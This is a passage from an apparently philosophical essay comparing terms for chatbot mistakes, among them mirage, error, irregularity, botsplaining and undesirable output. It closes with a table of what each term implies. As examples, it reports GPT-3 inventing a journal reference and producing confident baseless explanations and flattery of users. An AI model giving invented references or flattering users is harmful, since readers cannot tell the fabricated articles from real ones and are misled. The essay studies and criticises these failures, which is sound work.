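Role play explains less about the Dunn and Dunn reference. The character there is presumably a student or scholar, and GPT-3 would have played a competent one better by citing a real article. Role play therefore explains why GPT-3 gave a reference, but not why the reference was false, unless we add that the character was a dishonest student. Adding such details afterwards makes the explanation fit any output. The defence that a false statement is true in some imaginary world has the same weakness.

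Readers of a reference list also differ from a theatre audience, who know that the actor isn't really a Danish prince. Nobody has told these readers that the list may be part of a performance, and whatever part the model was playing, they need to know whether the articles exist.

### Plainer words

Some proposed terms don't describe the speaker's mind. A mirage is a real effect of light that a traveller mistakes for water, so calling an invented reference a "mirage" attributes the mistake to the reader. The comparison suits the Dunn and Dunn reference, which seems real until someone looks for the article. It suits the friend less well, because a reader has nowhere to check. The word is also no better than "hallucination" at showing who is responsible, since mirages occur naturally but a company made and sold GPT-3.

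Emily Bender and Nanna Inie proposed the term "undesirable output" in 2026. It implies nothing about perception, memory or intention, and it raises the useful question of who finds the output undesirable. But it covers insults, private data and dull prose as well as false statements. For Hofstadter, it also wouldn't cover the Egypt answer, because he was hoping for something like it. In the Northeastern University article, Usama Fayyad prefers "error", which is narrower but still doesn't distinguish an invented article from a wrong page number.

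Routledge wants several specific words instead of one general one. He suggests "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis, and "botlicking" for output that flatters the user. GPT-3's comment on the "bullet-point style" of an essay without bullet points would be botsplaining. The word is memorable, but it doesn't cover an invented reference or date, because neither is an explanation.

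Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, use Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities. An error is a mistake that other people can make sense of. An irregularity violates a certainty that meaningful talk depends on, and leaves the listener unable to understand what has gone wrong. A colleague who gives the wrong year for an article has made an error, but if he insists that the article lives in his kitchen, that is an irregularity.

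The Dunn and Dunn reference is an error in this sense, because readers know what it would take for the article to exist and how to check. The chat with a friend is also an error. The Egypt answer looks more like an irregularity, since a country can't cross a bridge, although the question had already violated that certainty. Ariso and Bannister want any replacement for "hallucination" to cover both errors and irregularities.

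They describe irregularities as entirely incomprehensible to users, which seems too strong. A user who knows that GPT-3 continues text can understand why it answered a question beginning with "when" with a date. Irregularities are also a less dangerous kind of error for most readers. Few people will believe that Egypt crossed a bridge, but they could easily mistake a plausible reference to an article on learning styles for a real one.

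Pantsar and Fabry ask what people would lose if they stopped using mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. For the Dunn and Dunn reference, they would lose very little, because a reader who sees "nonexistent article" knows what is wrong and what to check. A short general term is still convenient in a title or a search box, but each candidate carries assumptions. The table shows what each word suggests in ordinary or philosophical use, before any author redefines it. A dash means the word suggests nothing in particular.

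| Term | Perception | Memory | Intent | Concern for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Faulty | – | None | Usually sincere |
| Confabulation | – | Has a gap, which a false memory fills | No intent to deceive | Sincere |
| Fabrication, falsification | – | – | Often suggests deceit | Little or none |
| Hard bullshit | – | – | To mislead people about the speaker's aims | None |
| Soft bullshit | – | – | No intent to mislead people about the speaker's aims | None |
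| Lie | – | – | To make someone believe a statement the speaker thinks is false | Attends to the truth in order to hide it |
| Role play | – | – | Only the character's | Only the character's |
| Mirage | The reader's, and mistaken | – | None | – |
| Error | – | – | Usually none | Often suggests an attempt to be right |
| Irregularity | – | – | – | – |
| Undesirable output | – | – | – | – |
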